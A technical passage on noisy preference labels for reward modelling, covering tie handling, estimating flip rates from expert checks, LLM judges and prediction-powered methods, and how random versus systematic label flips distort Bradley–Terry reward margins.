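Their experiments support this for ordinary DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one stored as the winner. For summarization, they treated the pair with the smallest margin under an earlier DPO model as tied. Adding the tied pairs lowered performance in all three tasks (two translation sets and one summarization set) at nearly every distance from the reference policy.

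A builder who drops ties has to decide how small a score difference counts as a tie. Schmidt and colleagues looked for the difference below which human judgements stop following the score. They compared ranked lists, but the method also suits pairs of documents. When two lists' scores differed by less than 0.02, annotators preferred the higher-scoring list in 47 per cent of 36 comparisons. Above 0.02, they preferred it in 82 per cent.

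### Labelling ties one half

Instead of dropping a tie, a builder can keep it with a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 in place of a winner. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the loss

$$-z \log \sigma(m) - (1-z)\log \sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the reward model's margin and $z$ is the label. With $z = 1$ this is the standard loss. With $z = 0.5$ it is lowest at $m = 0$, so a tied pair pulls the two rewards together.

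On average, a label of 0.5 has the same effect as a winner chosen by coin flip but adds less randomness. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce or leave unchanged a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise. The proof assumes that the labels average out to the true preference probability. If that probability is 0.8, for example, 60 per cent of labels could be 1 and 40 per cent 0.5.

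In the experiments, a large reward model supplied the true probabilities, and two small reward models trained on labels drawn from them. Allowing a label of 0.5, instead of forcing a random winner, raised accuracy on RewardBench, an outside test of reward models, from 76.7 to 80.2 per cent for Llama and from 82.4 to 85.8 per cent for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training collection, the gains were under half a percentage point.

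A second experiment fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, so each added tie replaced an ordered pair. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
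| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

Models trained only on ties could satisfy the loss by giving every candidate the same reward, and they learned no useful order. When ties made up 25 to 75 per cent of the training pairs, they helped slightly on held-out pairs and had no consistent effect on RewardBench. They did far more to reduce overconfidence. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, Llama's average loss against the true probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33, and Gemma's fell from 6.48 to 0.60.

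### A tie as a third outcome

Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry give ties a probability of their own. With $m = r(a) - r(b)$, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967 is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(m-\alpha) - \sigma(-m-\alpha).$$

Its idea is that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold, which $\alpha$ represents. The Davidson model of 1970 is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m} + 2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-m/2}}{1 + e^{-m} + 2\nu e^{-m/2}}.$$

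It keeps the odds between the two possible winners the same as in Bradley–Terry, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, which make equal candidates tie half the time. With these values, the models predict the following for a margin of 2.

| Outcome | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ wins | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Tie | – | 0.25 | 0.39 |
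| $b$ wins | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if labels follow Rao–Kupper and ties are broken by coin flips, an ordinary reward model learns margins that are too small. In the example, $a$ wins with probability 0.71 plus half of 0.25, or about 0.83, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry margin of 1.61 instead of 2. Under Davidson with $\nu = 1$, the learned margin is exactly half the true one. Soft labels of 0.5 for ties shrink margins in the same way because they have the same average effect. The ranking doesn't change, so this matters little to a reranker that only sorts documents. But in reinforcement learning, smaller rewards have less weight against the penalty for straying from the reference policy.

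Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that treating ties as a third outcome is unnecessary, since a reward model doesn't need to predict ties and the extra parameter needs tuning. The two papers start from different assumptions. There is shrinkage to correct if people's judgements follow Rao–Kupper, but not if 0.5 labels average out to the Bradley–Terry probability.

### What keeping ties changed

Chen and colleagues trained DPO with each of the two tie models on the same clear and tied pairs that had harmed ordinary DPO. Both versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference policy.

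The margins changed more. On held-out tied translations with $\beta = 0.1$, their standard deviation was 13.2 with ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, 1.3 with Rao–Kupper and 2.0 with Davidson. The ordinary DPO model strongly preferred one of two nearly identical translations, in no consistent direction. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same problem in a video reward model, where Bradley–Terry often gave tied pairs sizeable margins and a loss with a tie outcome brought them close to zero.

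Liu, Ge and Zhu had two large language models identify ties in a set of over 160,000 human preference pairs. One found 847 and the other 3,553. The researchers then trained a chatbot on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, using either ordinary DPO with the original human labels or Rao–Kupper. The Rao–Kupper version won more comparisons as the share of ties rose, and won most clearly when all the pairs were ties.

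Every margin is zero at the start of DPO, and Guo and colleagues' derivation shows that the tie loss is lowest at zero. Training the Rao–Kupper version only on ties should therefore leave it the same as the reference policy. Its win in that last comparison suggests that training on the human labels for these pairs was worse than not training at all.

Guo and colleagues also used Rao–Kupper, on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs of which 0 to 30 per cent were ties. They report that their method predicts preferences better than DPO even on data without ties, so part of the benefit must come from the threshold $\alpha$, which requires a larger margin on ordered pairs.

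### Ordinal labels

An ordinal label records how much better one candidate is, for example on a seven-level scale from much worse to much better, with a tie in the middle. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of possible margins into intervals, one per level, and learns the boundaries together with the rewards. A tie corresponds to the interval around zero. With only three levels and symmetric boundaries, the probability model is the same as Rao–Kupper, except that $\alpha$ is learned during training.

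They trained three language models on two human-labelled datasets and compared the method with simpler ones, including soft labels. Their symmetric version had the best RewardBench average in three of the six model and dataset combinations. In one comparison, it made 282 errors against 433 for Bradley–Terry, and the average margin of those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of that fall may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the method penalizes large boundaries. The model also tolerated labels shifted by one level.

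Proxy scores can also supply ordinal labels. A document that leads to 14 correct answers out of 16 differs more from one that leads to 3 than from one that leads to 12, and a single answer from each can't show this. A builder who prefers soft labels can use a checked sample to set their values. When small-margin labels are right 60 per cent of the time, a label of 0.6 comes closer to Liu, Pan and colleagues' condition than a label of 1.

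### Which ties to keep

The training experiments above used chat responses, translations, summaries and videos, with ties that came from similar quality scores or from a capable model's judgement. A retrieval proxy can produce much less reliable ties. In the invented example, labelling all 300 ties as equal would train the model to give equal scores to the two documents in each pair, even though they differ in usefulness in 150 of the pairs. Dropping those 150 pairs would only waste them, whereas labelling them as ties would counteract what the model learns from the correctly ordered pairs.

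A tie is safe to keep when the reference order is based on usefulness to the generator and repeated answers show that the two documents are equally useful. Ties from a coarse score or from contradictory verdicts need a finer test first. If the builder can't run one, it is better to drop those ties.

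## Estimating the noise rate when the truth is mostly unknown

Counting all the reversed pairs requires a reference label for every pair, but a builder often has tens of thousands of proxy labels and only enough money to check a few hundred. The most dependable way to estimate the flip rate is to draw pairs at random, have experts work out the reference order for each, and count the reversals.

### Checking a random sample

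Suppose experts check 400 pairs and find that the proxy reversed 80 of them. The estimated flip rate is 20 per cent, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} = 0.02.$$

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 16 to 24 per cent. Halving its width takes four times as many checks. The size of the dataset hardly affects the width, so 400 checks give about the same precision for a million pairs as for 45,000.

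The 400 pairs must all have a strict order in both sets of labels. In the earlier invented example, only 450 of the 700 pairs kept for training met this condition, so experts would have to review about 620 pairs to find 400. The interval also assumes that the pairs are independent, which the team can arrange by drawing only one pair per question.

Splitting the sample by the proxy's margin shows where the errors are, which a single rate hides, and makes the estimate more precise. The table scales the earlier example up to 45,000 pairs and, for simplicity, assumes the reference produces no ties.

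| Proxy margin | Pairs | True flip rate | Checks in proportion to size | Checks for the narrowest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,000 | 45% | 98 | 136 |
| Medium | 18,000 | 17% | 160 | 167 |
| Large | 16,000 | 6% | 142 | 97 |

The last column follows a rule from survey statistics that allocates checks in proportion to a group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Groups with a flip rate near one half get more checks because their outcomes are the least predictable. The overall interval narrows only from ±3.9 to ±3.5 percentage points, but the team also learns that small-margin labels are little better than chance. The team must weight each group's rate by the group's size, because pooling the 400 results in the last column would give a flip rate of about 24 per cent instead of 20.

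The noise rate is worth estimating separately for each type of question, because the causes of error differ. Lucky guesses are common on yes/no questions, while exact match is more likely to reject a correct answer when the answer is a name with several forms.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested a more elaborate version on 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, for which they already had expert corrections. They grouped the records by submitted species and camera station, and updated their prediction of every group's error rate after each check. Estimating the overall error rate to within 2 points took a median of 603 checks, compared with 1,481 for a plain random sample with the usual interval. Most of the saving came from the predictions, since the method needed 814 checks even when it chose records uniformly at random. But on a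 set of corrected ImageNet labels, the method needed 1,394 checks, compared with 748 for the usual interval.

Part of that extra cost comes from a stronger guarantee. The usual interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but that condition fails if a team recomputes the interval after every batch and stops once it looks narrow enough. Lin and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate simultaneously with the stated probability, so the team can stop at any time.

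The experts can be wrong too. If they misjudge 5 per cent of pairs regardless of the proxy's label, a true flip rate of 20 per cent appears as 23 per cent (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05). A team that knows the experts' error rate can reverse the calculation to recover the true flip rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to the error rates of an automated judge, assuming that the judge's and the human's errors are independent given the true label. To estimate how often human labellers err, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) has two people label a random sample and an adjudicator decide the correct labels for a random subset of it.

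### Labels that a classifier doubts

Confident learning, the method behind the open-source library Cleanlab, looks for label errors without an expert. The builder splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. Suppose the labels are "good" and "bad", and the classifier gives responses labelled bad an average probability of 0.7 of being bad. That average becomes the threshold for responses labelled good. If one of them gets a probability of at least 0.7 of being bad, the method flags its label as a likely error. It checks responses labelled bad in the same way, with a separate threshold.

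Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
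| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues call these figures estimated noise ratios, but they don't measure how often a pair's label is flipped. The paper's reward models learn from labels on single responses, not on pairs. HH-RLHF consists of comparisons, so its 321,600 samples are probably the two responses from each of 160,800 pairs. If so, a good response that lost to a better one has a negative label. A classifier given only that response may treat the label as wrong, even though the pair's label is right.

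A flag also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. If a classifier can't distinguish good responses from bad ones, it gives all of them a probability near 0.5. The thresholds then also settle near 0.5, and roughly half the samples fall on the wrong side. The figure for SHP could therefore mean that nearly half the labels are wrong or that the classifier learned almost nothing. Experts could settle this by auditing a sample stratified into flagged and unflagged labels.

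The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a generator misreads tables so often that the proxy regularly prefers other documents to tables. A classifier trained on those labels learns that tables are bad, so it confidently predicts the same wrong labels and flags none of them. It may also flag the few pairs in which a table rightly won. Confident learning measures how well each label fits the others, so a low figure such as the 1.4 per cent for PKU-SafeRLHF is evidence that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct.

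### Agreement among judges

A builder can also have several language models judge the same pair and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this for grammar correction in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. Three models from different companies each chose the better of two corrections of a sentence, and the researchers kept the unanimous verdicts as training pairs.

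Four people then judged 50 retained pairs and 50 that the filter had discarded. At least three of the four agreed on a winner for 31 of the retained pairs and 19 of the discarded ones, so the filter seems to keep more of the pairs that are clearer to people. Where people agreed, they chose the models' winner in 24 of 31 retained pairs (77.4 per cent) and 11 of 19 discarded pairs (57.9 per cent). The 95 per cent intervals are about 60 to 89 per cent and 36 to 77 per cent, so the sample is too small to establish a difference in accuracy.

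A separate test on a public benchmark supports the same conclusion. The three judges matched human preferences on 76.0, 80.5 and 75.5 per cent of pairs, and their unanimous verdicts did so on 83.1 per cent. If judges with these accuracies erred independently, they would all be right on 46 per cent of pairs and all wrong on 1 per cent, so their unanimous verdicts would be about 98 per cent accurate. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes in the human labels, which count against all three judges at once, and the rest comes from the judges' tendency to err on the same pairs.

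Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure this with the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of two judges. It gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err on 8 per cent of pairs, that factor raises the share on which both err from 0.6 to about 5 per cent.

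Other panels show the same loss. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlations there were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which suggests that choosing judges from different families may help. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no such benefit among leading models, whose errors were about as correlated across companies as within one company.

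Shared errors also distort any noise rate inferred from disagreement. If two judges each err with probability $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$ of pairs. Disagreement on 20 per cent of pairs implies an error rate of 11 per cent if the errors are independent, but 21 per cent if $\rho$ is 0.4. Estimating $\rho$ requires checked labels, so agreement alone isn't enough to estimate the noise rate.

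### What one label can reveal

Even a perfect reward model couldn't identify every wrong label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a pair whose true margin $d$, the difference between the candidates' true rewards, is known. A clean label follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it sometimes favours the worse candidate. A flipped label is the opposite of what the clean label would have been. If clean and flipped labels are equally likely beforehand, no test that sees one label can tell them apart with an error rate below

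$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}.$$

The share of clean labels that go against the better candidate is 50 per cent at $d = 0$, 12 per cent at $d = 2$ and 0.7 per cent at $d = 5$. A label for the worse candidate at $d = 2$ may therefore be a recording error or one of the 12 per cent of clean labels that favour that candidate.

Flips are usually less common than clean labels, which makes it riskier to call a particular label a flip. With a flip rate of 20 per cent and a margin of 2, about 35 per cent of the labels that favour the worse candidate are clean. With a flip rate of 10 per cent, most of those labels are clean, so the best guess is that no label at that margin is a flip. Luo and colleagues also prove that finding every flip among $n$ pairs requires margins that grow like $\log n$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs.

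The limit applies to individual labels, not to the overall rate. At $d = 2$, a flip rate of 20 per cent raises the share of labels that favour the worse candidate from 12 to 27 per cent, which would be clear in a large sample. But this calculation requires the true margins, and a builder normally has only margins learned from the same noisy labels.

Luo and colleagues' own training method, RW-DPO, was much worse at finding flipped labels in chat preferences than in simulations. In simulations where only pairs with a margin of at least 3.5 had their labels flipped, it caught 95 per cent of the flips, and 91 per cent of the labels it flagged had been flipped. When they trained a language model on chat preferences with 10 to 30 per cent of the labels flipped at random, the method caught about 30 per cent of the flips, and at most half of the labels it flagged had been flipped.

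Repeated labels can reduce the error below the minimum for one label. If the same fault would flip every label on a pair, and the labels are otherwise independent, the minimum error at $d = 2$ falls from 12 per cent with one label to 4 per cent with three and 1.4 per cent with five. This again assumes that the true margin is known. If it is unknown, five labels favouring the same document could mean that the document is better or that the proxy has a persistent bias.

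For a generator-based proxy, repeating the judgement means sampling new answers or rewording the question. This exposes one-off slips and lucky guesses, but not consistent errors, such as misreading the same table every time.

### Combining checked labels with proxy labels

A few hundred expert checks give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, and thousands of verdicts from an automated judge give a precise but biased one. Prediction-powered estimation combines them. The judge says whether it thinks each proxy label is reversed, both for the checked pairs and for a large number of unchecked ones:

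$$\hat f = \bar Y_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\big(\bar J_{\text{unchecked}} - \bar J_{\text{checked}}\big)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the estimated flip rate, $\bar Y$ is the share of labels that the experts call reversed, $\bar J$ is the share that the judge flags as reversed, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the judge's labels. Suppose the experts call 20 per cent of the labels they check reversed, and the judge flags 27 per cent of those same labels and 26 per cent of the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $20 + (26 - 27) = 19$ per cent. If the checked pairs are a random sample, the judge's tendency to flag too many reversals cancels out.

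Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the prediction-powered estimate with the older Rogan–Gladen method, which estimates the judge's two error rates from the checked pairs and uses them to correct the flip rate it reports. They prove that the prediction-powered estimate has the smaller variance in large samples. The table uses their formulas to give the half-widths of 95 per cent intervals, in percentage points, for a true flip rate of 20 per cent, 400 checked pairs and 10,000 unchecked ones. Both judges in the table detect 90 per cent of reversed labels, but one wrongly reports 10 per cent of correct labels as reversed and the other 40 per cent.

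| Method | Judge with 10% false alarms | Judge with 40% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checks alone | ±3.9 | ±3.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.8 | ±9.2 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | ±3.2 | ±5.0 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ | ±2.7 | ±3.6 |

Using the better judge and the best $\lambda$ makes 400 checks as informative as about 820 without the judge. With the poorer judge, two of the methods do worse than ignoring the judge. *The RAT* (2026) reports this problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where labels from GPT-4o-mini added little to 200 human-annotated samples because the judge passed too many failures.

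More judge labels can't make up for a weak judge. If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', even unlimited judge labels can only reduce the variance of the estimate to $1 - r^2$ times what it would be with expert checks alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68 per cent of comparisons, but the correlation was only 0.18. With a correlation that low, using the judge could reduce the number of expert checks needed by at most about 3 per cent.

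The same idea can train a model as well as estimate a rate. The loss on human-labelled pairs takes the place of $\bar Y$, and the loss on proxy labels takes the place of $\bar J$. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the resulting parameter updates have a similar limit. As long as they remain unbiased, their variance generally can't fall below a level set by the number of human labels. ABC-Align accepts some bias to get below it. Each update uses

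$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{human}} + b\,g_{\text{pool}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{proxy}},$$

where $g_{\text{human}}$ and $g_{\text{proxy}}$ are the gradients (the directions in which to change the parameters) from the human and proxy labels on the same pairs, and $g_{\text{pool}}$ is the gradient from proxy labels on the large remainder. Setting $a = 1$ gives an unbiased update. A smaller $a$ lets in a share $1 - a$ of the proxy's bias in return for less variance. The method adjusts both weights during training, relying more on human labels when the proxy's bias is large and less when human labels are scarce.

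Frankel and colleagues trained reward models with human labels on 1 per cent of the pairs and randomly flipped 20 per cent of the labels on the rest. ABC-Align ordered 77 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70 per cent for an unbiased prediction-powered method and 64 per cent for training on the human labels alone. Because random flips are an easy case, the researchers also took proxy labels from weaker reward models, whose errors depended on features such as length and formatting. The table gives accuracy with human labels on 5 per cent of the pairs.

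| Proxy's agreement with human labels | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased method | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling all the labels improved results with the two better proxies and worsened them with the two worse ones, while ABC-Align did best with all four. In the last row, the proxy was an untrained model that agreed with people no more often than chance, yet ABC-Align still gained 5 points over human labels alone. Some of its advantage may therefore come from steadier training rather than from information in the proxy labels.

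## What noisy labels do to reward models

Two datasets with the same flip rate can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether the flips are random or systematic. If 10 per cent of labels are reversed at random, a reward model may still learn the right order for every pair, but if the reversals are concentrated in one kind of pair, it may consistently get that kind wrong. The calculations below follow both cases through the Bradley–Terry model and assume enough data for the reward model to match the label frequencies exactly.

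### Random flips shrink the margins

Let $m$ be the true margin of a pair, so that a clean label prefers candidate $a$ with probability $\sigma(m)$. If each label then flips with probability $e$, the probability that the recorded label prefers $a$ is

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(m) + e\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = (1-2e)\,\sigma(m) + e.$$

Suppose 90 per cent of clean labels mark $a$ as preferred and a fifth of all labels flip. A recorded label then marks $a$ as preferred with probability 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 = 0.74. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the label frequency, so the fitted margin falls from $\log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, still with $e = 0.2$.

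| Clean labels for the better candidate | Labels after flips | True margin | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

With a label error rate of $e = 0.2$, small margins are multiplied by about $1-2e = 0.6$. Large margins cannot exceed $\log\big((1-e)/e\big) \approx 1.39$, because even a flawless candidate loses a fifth of its comparisons. The model therefore gives clear wins and overwhelming wins nearly the same margin.

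Each pair keeps its true order as long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half. Subtracting one half from the formula gives $(1-2e)\big(\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\big)$, which then has the same sign as the true margin $m$. Only chance variation hides the order, so more data helps. The number of labels needed to find the order grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 2.8 at 20 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent.

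The guarantee covers only candidates that the dataset compares directly. Suppose document A has a true reward of 5 and is compared only with document C, whose reward is 0. Document B has a reward of 3 and is linked to C by a chain of comparisons through two other documents, with rewards of 2 and 1. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the margin between A and C shrinks from 5 to 1.36, while the three steps from B to C shrink from a total of 3 to 1.71. A model that scores each document separately would therefore rank B above A, however many labels it had. Comparing A with B directly would correct the ranking.

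### Systematic errors reverse the order

Now suppose that 10 per cent of pairs share a feature and their labels are always reversed, so the overall flip rate is 10 per cent. For example, the better document in these pairs might be a table, which the proxy always marks down. The better document is then labelled as preferred with probability $1-\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)$. A model flexible enough to recognise the feature can fit these pairs separately from the rest, with a margin of $-m$ instead of $m$. If the true probability is 0.90, the fitted probability is 0.10, and the margin goes from 2.20 to −2.20. The model therefore learns the wrong order for the pairs with the feature and the right order for the other 90 per cent.

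More data makes this worse. The table gives the chance that most of several independent labels on pairs of the same kind favour the worse candidate. Clean labels are right 90 per cent of the time.

| Labels on similar pairs | No flips | Random flips, 20% | Always reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 11% | 99.1% |
| 25 | Below 0.1% | 0.5% | Above 99.9% |

A reward model learns the wrong order for a given kind of pair when more than half of the labels on those pairs are flipped, even if the flip rate across the whole dataset is lower. If 40 per cent of labels on table pairs flip, a true preference probability of 0.90 becomes 0.58, and the model keeps the right order with a much smaller margin. If 60 per cent flip, it becomes 0.42 and the model prefers the wrong document.

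A test on held-out proxy labels can't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same reversals. If clean labels favour the better candidate 90 per cent of the time on every pair, the model that has learned to mark down tables agrees with 90 per cent of held-out labels, the same share that a correct model would match on clean data. If the labels are instead flipped at random at the same 10 per cent rate, a model that orders every pair correctly agrees with only 82 per cent of them, so it scores lower than the model that wrongly marks down tables.

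A model that couldn't recognise tables would still order every pair correctly, because it couldn't distinguish the reversed labels from random flips at a rate of 10 per cent. This is little help in retrieval, since any language model can recognise a table.

### Errors from answer quality are mostly systematic

Labels based on answer quality contain both random and systematic errors, but the systematic ones matter more. Their causes, such as misread tables, guesses that lean towards "no" and names with several forms, depend on the question, the document and the wording of the answer. Collecting more questions of the same sort therefore adds more labels with the same errors.

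Sampling the generator's answers still adds noise, but this noise can't reverse the order on average if the reference is usefulness. Suppose the generator answers correctly with probability $p_A$ from document A and $p_B$ from document B. One sampled answer from each document ranks A first with probability $p_A(1-p_B)$ and B first with probability $p_B(1-p_A)$. The first probability is larger exactly when $p_A > p_B$, so the more useful document wins more often than it loses.

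A consistent misreading counts as an error only under some reference orders, but a scoring rule that rejects correct wording produces systematic errors under all of them.

Many papers on preference noise assume that the noise depends on the pair's content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) links the probability of a flipped label to the text and to the relation between the two responses. Pan and colleagues expect more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Such noise can still leave the ranking of responses unchanged if it only makes close pairs harder to label.

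*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes this milder pattern. The probability of a correct label is one half for equal candidates and rises with the true difference in reward, $\Delta$. In the paper's simulations it equals $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ measures the annotator's skill and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. When $\beta$ is 1 and the rewards of two responses from the same language model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, only 67.5 per cent of labels are correct. Nearly a third of labels are therefore flipped, but no kind of pair has a flip rate above one half. The Bradley–Terry model already has this form, so the errors only multiply every margin by $\beta$. Reversing ten per cent of labels, all on one kind of document, would do more lasting harm.

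### Experiments with corrupted labels

Researchers usually test how label noise affects reward models by flipping preference labels at random. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of pairs from four public preference datasets. They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, then tested them on held-out pairs and on RewardBench. With 30 per cent of training labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best held-out accuracy. Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy holds up until 30 to 40 per cent of labels are flipped. RewardBench scores for chat and safety changed little until 40 per cent of labels were flipped.

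Reporting accuracy as a share of its peak understates the losses, because guessing already scores 50 per cent. A model that peaks at 70 per cent and keeps 79 per cent of that scores only about 55 per cent. The lowest share came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF, while every model trained on UltraFeedback or on Chatbot Arena votes kept at least 92 per cent of its peak accuracy. The added flips came on top of errors already in the data. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong at random, flipping 30 per cent of all labels would leave 38 per cent wrong.

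The models' confidence changed before their accuracy did. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the winner beats the loser moved towards 0.5 for every dataset and model size. This matches the derivation, in which a model fitted exactly to labels with 30 per cent random flips never predicts a probability above 0.7. Confidence fell fastest for HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena votes, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF had more errors to begin with.

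They also measured calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Each test pair entered the calculation in both orders. The researchers sorted the $n$ predictions into groups by probability and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{freq}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average predicted probability that the first candidate wins, and $\mathrm{freq}_b$ is how often it actually won. For UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30 per cent flipped. The model trained on the original labels was evidently overconfident, and flipping labels corrected this by shrinking the margins. This doesn't mean the reward model got better, because a model that gives every pair a probability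 of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero but can't rank anything.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared two kinds of corruption in the seven-level human labels of HelpSteer2, training their symmetric ordinal model on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one test, they moved a share of the labels one level up or down with equal probability. In the other, they replaced the original label with one drawn at random from the seven levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two reward model benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The last column gives the share of ordered pairs that random replacement reverses, calculated from the design.

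| Labels changed | Shifted: RewardBench | Shifted: RM-Bench | Random: RewardBench | Random: RM-Bench | Reversed by random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 43% |

The shifts don't depend on any feature of the pair, although the paper calls them systematic, and they never reverse a preference. A shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into "slightly better", but otherwise it changes only the strength of a preference. The stable scores therefore show tolerance of missed pairs, spurious pairs and misjudged strength. They are not evidence about labels that are repeatedly reversed on the same kind of pair.

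Random replacement also adds less noise than its percentages suggest, because only three of the seven levels favour the wrong candidate. Replacing half the labels reverses about 21 per cent of ordered pairs. Differences of a few points mean little in either test. With shifted labels, the score for RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 72.6 to 88.1 per cent when the share of changed labels rose from 75 to 100 per cent.

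In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) made labels ambiguous instead of flipping them. They trained a small network on 16,384 simulated comparisons between two actions whose true rewards were known. For 10 to 80 per cent of the comparisons, they replaced the true preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They measured regret, the true reward of the best action minus that of the action the network scored highest. As the share of ambiguous pairs grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run.

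These ambiguous labels are equivalent to random flips. If a share $q$ of pairs have labels that average out to a coin toss, the label frequency is $(1-q)\,\sigma(m) + q/2$, which is the flip formula with $e = q/2$. Making 80 per cent of pairs ambiguous therefore has the same effect as randomly flipping 40 per cent of labels. The correct order can still be recovered in principle, but this takes about 25 times as much data, and the simulation kept the number of comparisons fixed.

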